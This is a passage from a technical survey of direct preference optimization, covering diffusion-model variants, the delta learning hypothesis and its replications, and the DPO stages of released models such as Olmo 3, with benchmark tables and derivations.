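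Badanin chose this model from about 70 short runs because it scored best on the same kinds of measurement, so some of its lead is luck. A repeat with another random seed reached 64.8% on queen trades. The improvement over SFT is better supported than the choice of recipe, because all 20 variants that Badanin retested on 1,000 games per prompt followed the three style prompts better than the SFT model did.

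The chosen run took 20 minutes on one graphics processor and used 560,000 games. A model trained on 27 million games was better at telling right descriptions from wrong ones, but when asked for early queen trades, it made them in only 58.7% of games. Badanin's experiments don't include extra SFT with the same compute as the DPO run, or reinforcement learning, although a program could count queen trades and reward them directly.

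### Diffusion models

DPO needs the probability of each answer, which is hard to compute for a diffusion model. Such a model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. Many sequences of partly cleaned images can end in the same picture, so computing the picture's exact probability would require a sum over all those sequences. DPO for diffusion models therefore needs a substitute for the log-probability.

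Kim, Choi and Han (2026), in *D2PO*, construct such a substitute for a related problem. They leave the image model's weights alone and train only the settings of the sampler, which decide when each step takes place and how strongly the prompt guides it. For given starting noise, the sampler always produces the same image $x_\phi$. That image has a probability of 1 and every other image a probability of 0, so the log-ratios in DPO are undefined. The researchers replace this distribution with one that gives more probability to images closer to the sampler's output:

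$$\pi_\phi(x) \propto \exp\big(-\alpha\, d(x, x_\phi)\big)$$

The normalizing constant cancels when one compares two images, just as $Z(x)$ did in the original derivation. What takes the place of the margin is a difference of distances:

$$\big[d(x_c, x_{\mathrm{ref}}) - d(x_c, x_\phi)\big] - \big[d(x_r, x_{\mathrm{ref}}) - d(x_r, x_\phi)\big]$$

where $x_c$ and $x_r$ are the chosen and rejected images and $x_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference sampler's output. If training moves the output from a distance of 5 to 3 from the chosen image, and from 2 to 4 from the rejected one, the result is 2 − (−2) = 4. To measure distance, the method adds noise to both images and compares the noise that the diffusion model predicts for each.

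The current sampler makes each image twice, and the version with more steps is labeled as better, so no person has to rank them. As the sampler improves, so do the chosen images. Kim and colleagues report better images at low step counts than from samplers trained to imitate the output of a slower one. Because the image model is frozen, its weights can't lose any other ability. However, the implicit reward depends on the chosen measure of distance, and the labeling rule is valid only if more steps always give a better image.

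## Controlled experiments: improving a model with answers weaker than its own

A preference pair can improve a model even when both answers in the pair are worse than the one the model would have written. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) named this idea and ran the main tests of it in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. Delta is their word for the quality gap between the chosen and the rejected answer.

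The researchers first filtered UltraFeedback, removing every answer by a model that ranked about as high as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, or higher, on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. Imitating the chosen answer in each pair cut its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, as one would expect from weaker text. Using DPO on the same pairs instead raised the score to 64.5. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 57.8 before training, 54.0 after imitation and 59.0 after DPO.

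### The hypothesis

Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the utility of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, which can stand for human preference or any other quality one wants more of, and let $M$ be the model to improve. The delta learning hypothesis is that natural preference pairs exist, with $\mu(x,y_c) > \mu(x,y_r)$, for which two conditions hold:

1. The chosen answer's utility is no higher than what $M$ already achieves, so SFT on it hurts $M$ or at best does nothing.
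2. Preference training on the pair raises $M$ above $\mu(x,y_c)$.

The hypothesis is only that such pairs exist, so a few clear cases would confirm it and no number of failures could refute it. A developer also needs to know which pairs work and how much they improve a good model.

### Three bold headings over two

The simplest test defines utility as the number of bold headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote answers with exact numbers of headings, and Geng and colleagues trained the same model on 16,384 examples of them. They then asked it for answers with bold sections and counted:

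| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

Both answers in the 3-over-2 pairs had fewer headings than the model normally wrote, and training the model to imitate either kind of answer lowered its heading count. DPO on the same pairs raised the count almost fourteenfold. Reversing the preferences lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings barely changed it, so the increase came from which answer was preferred and not from DPO training in general.

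The model scores very well on the chosen measure, but nobody would want the resulting text. In the researchers' printed example, the number of headings rises from 5 to 89, and almost every word is in bold. The pairs favored more headings but contained no information about how many are enough. DPO can amplify any consistent difference between chosen and rejected answers in this way, whether or not anyone intended it. Park and colleagues saw a milder case, in which a difference of a few tokens in the data doubled the length of a model's answers. SFT also overshot, producing almost 25 headings after training on answers with nine.

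### A model's own answers over a weaker model's

In the next test, the paired answers differed in general quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct each answered the same 50,000 prompts, always picking the most probable token. Geng and colleagues then trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers to the 3B model's. The 8B model had written all the chosen answers, so none could be better than what it already wrote.

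| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| SFT on its own answers | 62.7 |
| DPO, own answers over the 3B model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, the 3B model's answers over its own | 63.2 |

Seven of the eight scores rose, with the largest gain, 1.8 points, on following instructions. The score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, fell by 1.3 points. The average gain of 0.4 points is small enough that a different random seed might erase it. The reversed control makes the gain more credible, because training on the original and reversed pairs produced models 1.1 points apart, one above the starting model and one below it. The researchers also tuned the settings on only one of the eight benchmarks, GSM8K.

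### Replacing the Tülu 3 preference data

The test that drew attention, by Geng and colleagues, was much larger and reused the prompts from Tülu 3's preference data. The Allen Institute for AI had made that data by collecting answers to 271,000 prompts from many models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, and paying about $10,000 for GPT-4o to score them. Geng and colleagues kept the same starting checkpoint, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but took every chosen answer from one small model and every rejected answer from the next smaller model in its family, without having a judge check which answer was better.

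| Preference data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Chosen model's own average | Average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | | 63.0 |

The 0.4-point lead over the original data means little, since Geng and colleagues tuned the settings and the dataset size and kept the best of five random seeds. The developers of Tülu 3 had also picked the best of several seeds. More importantly, data from two small models did about as well as data that required large models and a paid judge.

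Although the small models were weaker than the student on average, they were better at some tasks. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on MATH, against 31.2 for the Tülu checkpoint, so the rise to 42.6 after DPO doesn't show that the student surpassed its teachers. GSM8K is better evidence, because the student started at 76.0, slightly above Llama 3.2 3B's 75.7, and reached 81.5 after DPO. With Qwen 2.5 1.5B as the teacher, which scored only 66.2, the student still reached 79.8.

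A further test relabelled the best dataset with GPT-4o, which agreed with the model-size labels on 80.5% of pairs. The resulting average was 62.9, so using GPT-4o as the judge did not improve the average over labelling by model size. Another test changed the student to OLMo-2-7B-SFT. Training on pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B raised its average from 50.0 to 55.0, while the original OLMo 2 preference data raised it to 54.8.

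DPO also made the Tülu model easier to jailbreak (trick into answering requests it should refuse). Its average resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7 with the best weak pairs and to 79.1 with the original data. Geng and colleagues suggest that the weak pairs had this effect because they favored answers from Qwen 2.5 3B, which is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.2 3B resists jailbreaks better than the 1B model, yet preferring its answers also lowered the Tülu model's resistance, to 82.0.

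### Large gains before preference training, small gains after

The 6.2-point gain was on a checkpoint that had been through SFT but no preference training. Weak pairs added 0.4 points in one experiment and 0.6 in another on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained on preferences. Only the Llama model was already strong in the sense of being fully post-trained.

Both models were trained from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, so their scores are comparable. After DPO on weak pairs, the Tülu model scored 42.6 on MATH and 83.4 on GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 43.0 and 83.7 before Geng and colleagues trained it further. The weak pairs may therefore have substituted for ordinary preference training, and may add little to a model that has already had it. However, the two experiments used different pairs as well as different models, and the researchers did not train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct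 on the Qwen pairs that worked so well for Tülu.

### How large the gap has to be

The Qwen 2.5 family has seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which gives 21 ways to pair a larger model with a smaller one. Geng and colleagues built a dataset from each pairing and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on it. They also had GPT-4o score 10,000 answers from each Qwen model on a scale of 1 to 5. The trained model's average score rose with the gap in GPT-4o's scores between chosen and rejected answers until the gap was about 0.55, and then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve.

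The quality of the chosen answers also mattered, but once they were about as good as the student's own, better ones added little. Answers from Qwen 1.5B, the only chosen model far weaker than the student, helped less than the gap in quality between them and the rejected answers would predict. SFT helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than the student, and its gains rose steadily with their quality. But SFT on answers from the 72B model still gained less than DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model. The Tülu checkpoint had already been through SFT on strong answers, which probably left less to gain from further imitation.

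For each chosen model, the researchers plotted the best result from all its pairings. This favours the large models, since the 72B model had six pairings and the 1.5B model had only one, but the large models still gained little.

Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the student worse than it started. In each pairing, both answers were much better than the student's own and only slightly different in quality. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers both fell during training, which is the likelihood displacement described earlier. Geng and colleagues suggest that DPO was teaching the student to avoid good answers. A developer who replaces weak pairs with pairs of excellent answers can therefore end up with a worse model.

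### Why two poor teachers can help

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the result for linear classifiers, mostly using geometry. A classifier is a direction $\theta$ in a high-dimensional space, and it labels a point 1 if the point lies on the side that $\theta$ points to. The true labels come from a classifier $\theta^*$. If the points are spread evenly in all directions, a classifier's accuracy depends only on its angle to $\theta^*$. An accuracy of 80% corresponds to an angle of 36°, 70% to 54°, and 60% to 72°.

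Suppose the student is right 80% of the time, the chosen labels come from a teacher that is right 70% of the time, and the rejected labels come from a teacher that is right 60% of the time. When the teachers give the same label, the two updates to the student cancel. Averaged over all points, training moves the student along the stronger teacher's direction minus the weaker teacher's, with each direction scaled to length 1.

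Each of these directions splits into a part along $\theta^*$ and an error part at right angles to it. The parts along $\theta^*$ have lengths 0.59 for the better teacher and 0.31 for the worse one, against 0.81 for the student. Copying either teacher completely would make the student worse, although a small step towards one can help if its errors are unrelated to the student's. The difference between them has a part of +0.28 along $\theta^*$, which helps, plus the difference between their errors, which hurts only if it lines up with the student's own error. Write $\alpha$ for the part along $\theta^*$ and $e$ for the error part, with subscripts 0, $c$ and $r$ for the student and the two teachers. Training then improves the student at first if

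$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r\rangle > 0$$

In the example, the useful term is 0.28 × 0.35, or about 0.10. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, so the harmful term is close to zero if the teachers' errors are random. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs would improve this student.

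If all the errors are exactly at right angles, the student's accuracy rises only from 80% to about 80.2%, even when training stops at the ideal moment. Training for too long turns the student towards the difference vector, which is right only 57% of the time, worse than either teacher. The gain also contains the factor $1-\alpha_0^2$, so it shrinks as the student gets better. Teachers with similar errors would improve the student more, because subtracting one direction from the other cancels the errors they share.

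Language models differ greatly from this setting. The proof uses a simplified loss with no reference model and no logistic function, so the updates never weaken. It also assumes that errors are unrelated, whereas language models learn from overlapping text and make many of the same mistakes. By the condition above, a student that shares the rejected teacher's errors benefits, but one that shares the chosen teacher's errors may get worse.

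### The case for chosen quality

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that the quality of the chosen answers matters much more than that of the rejected ones. They started from the same checkpoint, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. For each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, they collected five answers, ranked them with a reward model, and trained on different combinations. The last column below is the unweighted average of each model's scores on AlpacaEval 2, MMLU, IFEval, TruthfulQA and GSM8K.

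| Chosen | Rejected | Gap in reward score | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | | 12.7 | 54.5 |
| Best | Worst | 7.61 | 36.5 | 64.3 |
| Best | Medium | 3.25 | 34.2 | 62.8 |
| Best | High | 2.29 | 33.6 | 62.0 |
| High | Worst | 5.32 | 30.9 | 62.5 |
| Medium | Worst | 4.36 | 26.7 | 60.2 |
| Low | Worst | 3.64 | 25.8 | 59.8 |

On AlpacaEval 2, improving the chosen answer from low to best quality added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected answer from high to worst added only 2.9. Improving the chosen answer against a fixed rejected one also widens the quality gap between them, so this comparison alone can't separate the effect of a better chosen answer from that of a wider gap. Comparing best-over-medium pairs with low-over-worst pairs does separate them, because the gaps are similar. Training on the best-over-medium pairs scored 8.4 points higher.

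Pan and colleagues tested the gap between chosen and rejected answers more cleanly by keeping the chosen answers identical and changing the rejected ones. Widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 added 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 added 0.8. When the gap was nearly constant, better chosen answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points.

The contrast looks sharper on AlpacaEval 2 than on the other benchmarks. Averaged over five benchmarks, better chosen answers added 4.5 points and worse rejected answers added 2.3. The weakest pairs in the table, low over worst, already produced more than half of the total improvement (5.3 of 9.8 points).

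Their theory doesn't rule out learning from weak answers either. Suppose the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt come independently from distributions $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$. The policy that minimizes the DPO loss is then

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Pan and colleagues infer that DPO can't be expected to produce answers much better than the chosen ones. That holds if beta is 1 and the reference model wrote the rejected answers, because the formula then reduces to $\pi_c$, the distribution of chosen answers. In general, though, the result depends on the ratio of the chosen to the rejected distribution, which is the delta learning hypothesis in another notation. Take a question with one right and one wrong answer, where the source of the chosen answers is right 40% of the time, the source of the rejected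 answers 30%, and the student 80%. At a beta of 1, the formula multiplies the student's odds of being right by 1.56, so it would be right 86% of the time, more often than either source. At a beta of 0.1, it would be right 99.7% of the time.

### When DPO reduces to imitation

Pan and colleagues also proved that one kind of online DPO is nearly the same as SFT on the chosen answers. In their setting the chosen answers stay fixed, and the current policy writes a new rejected answer at every step. Early in training every pair has a gradient weight close to one half. The average gradient of $\log\pi_\theta$ over answers that the policy itself writes is zero, because its probabilities must always sum to 1. The pushes against the rejected answers therefore cancel, leaving the push towards the chosen ones and a small KL penalty:

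$$\nabla\mathcal{L} \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

This holds only while beta times the log-ratios is small and the rejected answers are an unfiltered sample from the current policy. It doesn't describe online DPO as Lanchantin and colleagues ran it, where the model writes all the answers and a scorer sorts them into chosen and rejected. It also doesn't describe DPO on a fixed dataset of answers from two other models.

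Their experiment partly supports the theorem. When the best UltraFeedback answers were the chosen ones, this form of online DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and SFT scored 35.8. Their scores on each of the other four benchmarks differed by less than a point. But ordinary offline DPO, which used the same chosen answers and rejected the worst ones, did better. It averaged 64.3 over the five benchmarks, compared with 62.4 for online DPO and 61.6 for SFT. The rejected answers therefore helped when they came from a source other than the student.

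Where the theorem does apply, weak chosen answers are harmful because imitating weaker text makes a model worse. The reversed control on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is close to that case. It used the 3B model's answers as chosen and the student's own as rejected, and the score fell.

### Sampling better answers

In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) examined how the source of the answers affects each training step. Two people worked on both this paper and the one by Pan and colleagues, so its support for that paper is not fully independent. Kim and colleagues proved that a gradient step raises an answer's probability if the answer wins its comparisons more often than the current model predicts, and leaves the probability unchanged if the answer never appears in the data. Their theorem treats each answer as a separate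 entry in a table, so taken literally it implies that DPO could never teach a model an answer better than those in its pairs. But when they trained a real model for one step on a single pair, an answer similar to the chosen one also became more likely, though it was not in the data.

They then analysed a model simple enough to solve, in which an answer is a single number and the reward falls with the square of its distance from a target. If $w_0$ is the model's starting weight, $w^*$ the correct one and $\sigma_0^2$ the starting variance of its answers, repeated rounds of ideal online DPO give

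$$w_t = w^* + \frac{\beta}{\beta + 2t\sigma_0^2}\,(w_0 - w^*)$$

With a beta of 0.1 and a variance of 0.05, half of the error remains after one round, a third after two and a quarter after three. Replacing one answer in each pair with the best of several samples strengthens the training signal most when the model is far from the target. Close to the target, the same change flattens the loss, which can slow learning. Better sampling should therefore help less when the model is already good, at least in this simple case.

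Their language-model experiment again used Tülu-3-8B-SFT and UltraFeedback. They replaced the chosen answers with the model's own samples that a reward model scored highest, and the resulting model beat ordinary DPO in 52.7% of comparisons. A second round, with new samples from the improved model, raised the win rate to 58.6%, but this figure doesn't separate the effect of better answers from that of extra training. Improving the chosen answers while keeping the rejected ones also widens the quality gap between them, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gains came from the better chosen answers or the wider gap.

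### How much the studies disagree

All three groups used the same checkpoint, so their different conclusions can't be due to the starting model. That checkpoint had been through SFT only, so they disagree about a model that still had easy gains available.

Geng and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen answers matters when it is below the student's level, but hardly at all above it. Pan and colleagues ranked answers against each other but gave no reward score for the student's own answers. Their results agree with Geng and colleagues' if most of the lower-ranked answers were worse than the student's, and conflict otherwise. Scoring the student's answers with the same reward model would be a simple way to check.

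The studies also held different things fixed. Geng and colleagues varied the model that wrote the answers, so each dataset had one style of chosen answer and one style of rejected answer. In their 21 datasets, a wider gap between the two often came with a better chosen answer, so their curve alone can't show which of these mattered. Pan and colleagues used a reward model to pick among answers from many models, and measured the effect mainly on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers. The reward model and the judge may score the same styles highly, which would make the quality of the chosen answer look more important on AlpacaEval 2 than on mathematics or factual questions. Pan and colleagues trained with standard DPO and a beta of 0.1 for two passes over the data, while Geng and colleagues used the length-normalized loss and a beta of 5 or 10 for one pass.

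Both sets of results support using weak pairs with a clear gap in quality when nothing better exists. They also support getting better chosen answers when the current ones are below the student's level or when the goal is chat quality. A pair may do harm if both answers are excellent and nearly equal.

### Contrastive weak-to-strong generalization

One way to raise chosen quality without a stronger model is to get better answers out of a weak one. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) does this by comparing a weak model before and after its own preference training. At each step, the method keeps only tokens that are reasonably probable under the trained weak model $\pi_{\text{after}}$ and scores them by

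$$(1-\alpha)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}}{\pi_{\text{before}}} + \alpha\log\pi_{\text{after}}$$

The ratio is DPO's implicit reward for one token, without the factor beta. Suppose preference training raised the probability of token A from 0.2 to 0.4 and left token B at 0.5. Ordinary sampling still favours B. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, A scores 0.37 and B scores −0.14, so the method favours A. The quality gap between the two versions of the weak model therefore affects which tokens are chosen during generation.

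The strong model first imitates these answers through SFT. It then writes its own answer to each prompt, and DPO trains it to prefer the contrastive answer to its own. With 3-billion-parameter models as the weak models, the method improved Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both already post-trained, by about 16.5% on average on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

The teachers were probably not weaker on those two benchmarks. After its own DPO training, the 3B Llama had a length-adjusted score of 31.4 on AlpacaEval 2. In Lee, Han and colleagues' comparison of methods that adjust beta, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 26.0 on the same measure before further training. The contrastive answers should be even better. The DPO stage also pairs fixed answers with the student's own. At the start of training, this is the situation in which Pan and colleagues showed that DPO acts like imitation. The result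 shows that a small, well-trained chat model can teach a larger one, which is a weaker claim than the delta learning hypothesis.

### Replications from 2026

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on long reasoning with Nemotron-8B, a model Nvidia had already trained for reasoning. In one set of pairs, answers from s1-7B, a weak 7-billion-parameter model, were preferred over answers from its 3-billion-parameter sibling, with no check of correctness. In the other set, correct answers from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model, were preferred over incorrect ones. DPO improved Nemotron-8B's mathematics by similar amounts with both sets. Training it to imitate s1-7B's answers instead made it worse, although imitating DeepSeek-R1's improved it.

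They then kept the rejected answers from s1-3B and took the chosen ones from stronger and stronger models. Scores in mathematics, the subject of the training data, hardly changed, while scores in science and coding kept rising. They attribute the gains to the wider gap between chosen and rejected answers, but the chosen answers also got better, so the result could also support Pan and colleagues' view.

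Neither account explains another of their experiments as well. They paired answers from the same 4-billion-parameter model in all four combinations of correct and incorrect. The student's average in mathematics rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when the incorrect answer was chosen over the correct one. Lee and colleagues conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. But incorrect solutions should usually contain worse reasoning, so preferring them should have hurt performance, as the reversed pairs did for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Part of the gain may come from something all four datasets share, such as format. Training on randomly ordered pairs would have tested this.

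Model size can also be a poor guide to quality. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B was trained on pairs from two versions of ZeroSearch, a family of models trained to use search. The 7B version wrote the chosen answers and the 3B version wrote the rejected ones. The training lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, by 1.3 points. Across the paper's datasets, checking against the known answers showed which answer was better in only 17.6% to 23.6% of pairs, mostly because both answers were wrong in the rest. Among the pairs that could be ranked this way, the larger model was right in 84.5% to 89.1% on agent tasks but only about two thirds on reasoning tasks.

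*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) presents the most serious challenge. The preference data for OLMo 2 1B drew on many models and a judge. Curci and colleagues replaced the answers in it with ones from one larger and one smaller model. Training on the original data raised the SFT checkpoint's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while training on the replacement data lowered it by 0.14 points, averaged over the model pairs they tried. Six other models, mostly finished chat models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also improved with the original data. With pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, three of them got worse and the other three gained far less or nothing.

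Their explanation is that a fixed pair of models leaves a signature in the data. If a feature of style appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen answers and $p_r$ of the rejected ones, a program that looks only at that feature can identify the chosen answer with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the model that writes the chosen answers uses headings in 70% of them and the model that writes the rejected answers uses headings in 20%, headings alone identify the chosen answer 75% of the time. Adding prompts doesn't make headings less predictive, because the same two models answer all of them. DPO can then lower its loss by learning the style, as it did in the experiment with bold headings. With many models, the one that uses more headings is sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so headings are less predictive. Adding more models without a judge recovered part of the lost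 performance for most students.

This doesn't overturn the hypothesis. The chosen answers often came from models much stronger than the student, so the experiments tested the use of a single pair of models more than learning from weak answers. In some pairings, such as Gemma 2 27B over 9B, both models were far stronger than the 1B student, and Geng and colleagues also found similar pairings harmful. But that can't easily explain the result for Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-0.6B, where the gap was large and the rejected answers came from a very small model. Curci and colleagues also chose their settings on separate evaluation data, while Geng and colleagues reported the best of five seeds, so part of the difference may come from how hard each group searched for a good run. Until someone tests both recipes on the same students with the same tuning, pairs from several models are the safer choice.

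## Evidence from full training pipelines of released models

Developers of released models usually run DPO as one of several training stages. A common order is SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and a few developers publish scores after each stage. Comparing the scores before and after DPO shows whether it still helps once a well-equipped team has done its best with SFT.

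Released pipelines are weaker evidence about what caused a gain. A DPO stage brings new data as well as a new loss, and either could explain an improvement. Teams also try several settings and keep the checkpoint they like best, so part of a published gain may be luck. Repeating the whole pipeline with other random seeds would show how much, but few teams can afford it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that producing its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors, at a cost of $2.75 million.

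*Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026), by two members of the Olmo 3 team, describes two SFT checkpoints, the weaker of which became much better than the other after DPO. The gain from DPO therefore depends on the starting checkpoint, and a team that chooses a checkpoint by SFT scores alone may choose the wrong one.

### Llama 3, Tülu 3 and the models since

In 2024, Meta post-trained Llama 3 in several rounds. In each round, a reward model selected the best of the model's own answers for SFT, and Meta then applied DPO using recent human preference data. Meta also tried PPO, and reported that DPO needed less computation at that scale and did better on instruction following.

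Tülu 3 came out the same year with its data and code. Its DPO stage used the preference data described in the previous section, in which GPT-4o rated answers from a pool of 22 models. The final training stage was RLVR.

Many developers of open reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, then left preference training out. Ettinger and colleagues explain that the field saw it mainly as a way to match human taste, while these developers wanted better mathematics and code. Open projects have since taken different routes:

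| Model | Year | Stages after base training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 2025 | Reinforcement learning |
| OpenThoughts3 and s1 | 2025 | SFT |
| SmolLM3 | 2025 | SFT, DPO |
| Olmo 3 Think and Instruct | 2025 | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | 2025 | RLVR |
| Instella-MoE | 2026 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning, distillation |

Dharma-AI and Liquid AI, whose work on repetition loops was discussed earlier, have also recently used DPO. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) compared ten technical reports from April 2025 to April 2026 and concluded that combining DPO with GRPO has become standard for image generators.

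The leading laboratories disclose much less, so outsiders can't tell from public reports whether the strongest models went through DPO. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) describe the training methods behind proprietary models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 as opaque, and say that most developers who release weights only partly document their recipes.

SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, resembles Olmo 3 most closely because both teams preferred answers from Qwen 3 32B to those from Qwen 3 0.6B. Their agreement is mild evidence that the pairing works, but they had few alternatives because few open models published their reasoning at the time. Ettinger and colleagues therefore could not build a large pool of models like the one for Tülu 3. SmolLM3's training ended with DPO, whereas Olmo 3 went on to reinforcement learning. In tests by Liu and colleagues,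 the finished SmolLM3 averaged 58.1, and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model averaged 69.8 after its DPO stage. The two models differ in size and in all their training before DPO, so the gap can't be credited to either preference stage.

### Olmo 3: a gain where imitation failed

Olmo 3 has a Think version, which reasons at length, and an Instruct version, which answers directly, each in 7B and 32B sizes. For Think, the team removed unsuitable chosen answers but left the rejected ones unfiltered, on the theory that a flaw in a rejected answer can still provide a useful contrast. The 7B Think model trained on 150,000 pairs and the 32B on 200,000, both in one pass.

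The most informative test compared DPO with further imitation. The team took a development version of the 7B model that had finished SFT and trained one copy to imitate the chosen answers and another to prefer them to the rejected ones:

| Model | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
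| Qwen 3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected answers | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Olmo 7B after SFT | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| With more SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| With DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

AIME is the mathematics competition from earlier sections, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IFEval tests whether answers follow precise instructions such as a word limit. Imitation lowered all ten scores, while DPO raised seven of them.

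Ettinger and colleagues suspect that imitation failed because the chosen answers were weaker than those the model had already learned from. That is possible, but the earlier answers came from different reasoning models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and the change in style alone might have hurt the model's performance. Gentler imitation training might also have done less damage. The result is still useful to developers whose good answers no longer improve a model through imitation.

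The teacher, Qwen 3 32B, still averaged 83.2, more than ten points above the student after DPO. The student scored higher only on HumanEval+, a coding test, with 91.5 against 90.9, a difference small enough to be chance. So the experiment differs from those in which Geng, Ivison and colleagues used chosen answers from models weaker than the student. Olmo 3 shows that DPO can use a stronger model's answers to improve the student even after imitating them has stopped helping.

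### DPO before reinforcement learning

A second comparison tested whether reinforcement learning makes the DPO stage unnecessary. The team ran 1,000 steps of RLVR on the 7B Think model, once from the SFT checkpoint and once from the DPO checkpoint. These are the averages over the same ten benchmarks:

| Starting point | Without RLVR | With RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 |

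DPO added 2.6 points before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the model trained with DPO was still 2.2 points ahead of the one trained without it, so the gains from the two stages overlapped very little. In these averages, reinforcement learning added slightly less after DPO (1.4 points) than straight after SFT (1.8 points), although Ettinger and colleagues write that it brings greater improvements after DPO. The model trained with DPO finished higher because of its lead before reinforcement learning.

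The DPO model's advantage over the SFT model as a starting point for reinforcement learning varied by task. On Omega, a set of math problems resembling the reinforcement learning data, both models ended at about the same level. On AIME 2025, the SFT model nearly caught up. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, the DPO model kept its lead throughout. Reinforcement learning also reversed some of DPO's gains, lowering the score on LiveCodeBench from 75.1 to 73.4 and on AIME 2024 from 74.6 to 73.2.

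The team cautions that the scores come from a single evaluation run, although its SFT and DPO scores are identical to the three-run averages it reports elsewhere. Based on its figures for how much scores vary when the same model is retested, the noise in a ten-benchmark average should be about 0.2 points, so it is unlikely to explain a two-point gap. Variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because each of the four averages comes from a single trained model.

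The length of the reinforcement learning run also matters. The team first trained the 32B model for 750 steps. They later continued to 2,300 steps, which took another 21 days on 224 GPUs, and released the result as Olmo 3.1. Its AIME 2025 score rose from 72.5 to 78.1 and had not levelled off. DPO had added 4.5 points on that test, and a full sweep of learning rates for the DPO stage took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs per run. Nobody has shown that an SFT model would still trail a DPO model after a reinforcement learning run as long as Olmo 3.1's, but DPO raises the starting point with little compute.

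### New solutions or more reliable ones

A model can improve by solving the same problems more often or by solving ones it used to miss. Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, helps to tell these apart. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the 7B DPO model scored higher than the SFT model at every k up to 32, even though its answers varied less. If DPO had only made the model more consistent, this lead should have disappeared at large k. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that DPO expanded the range of problems the model can solve by reasoning.

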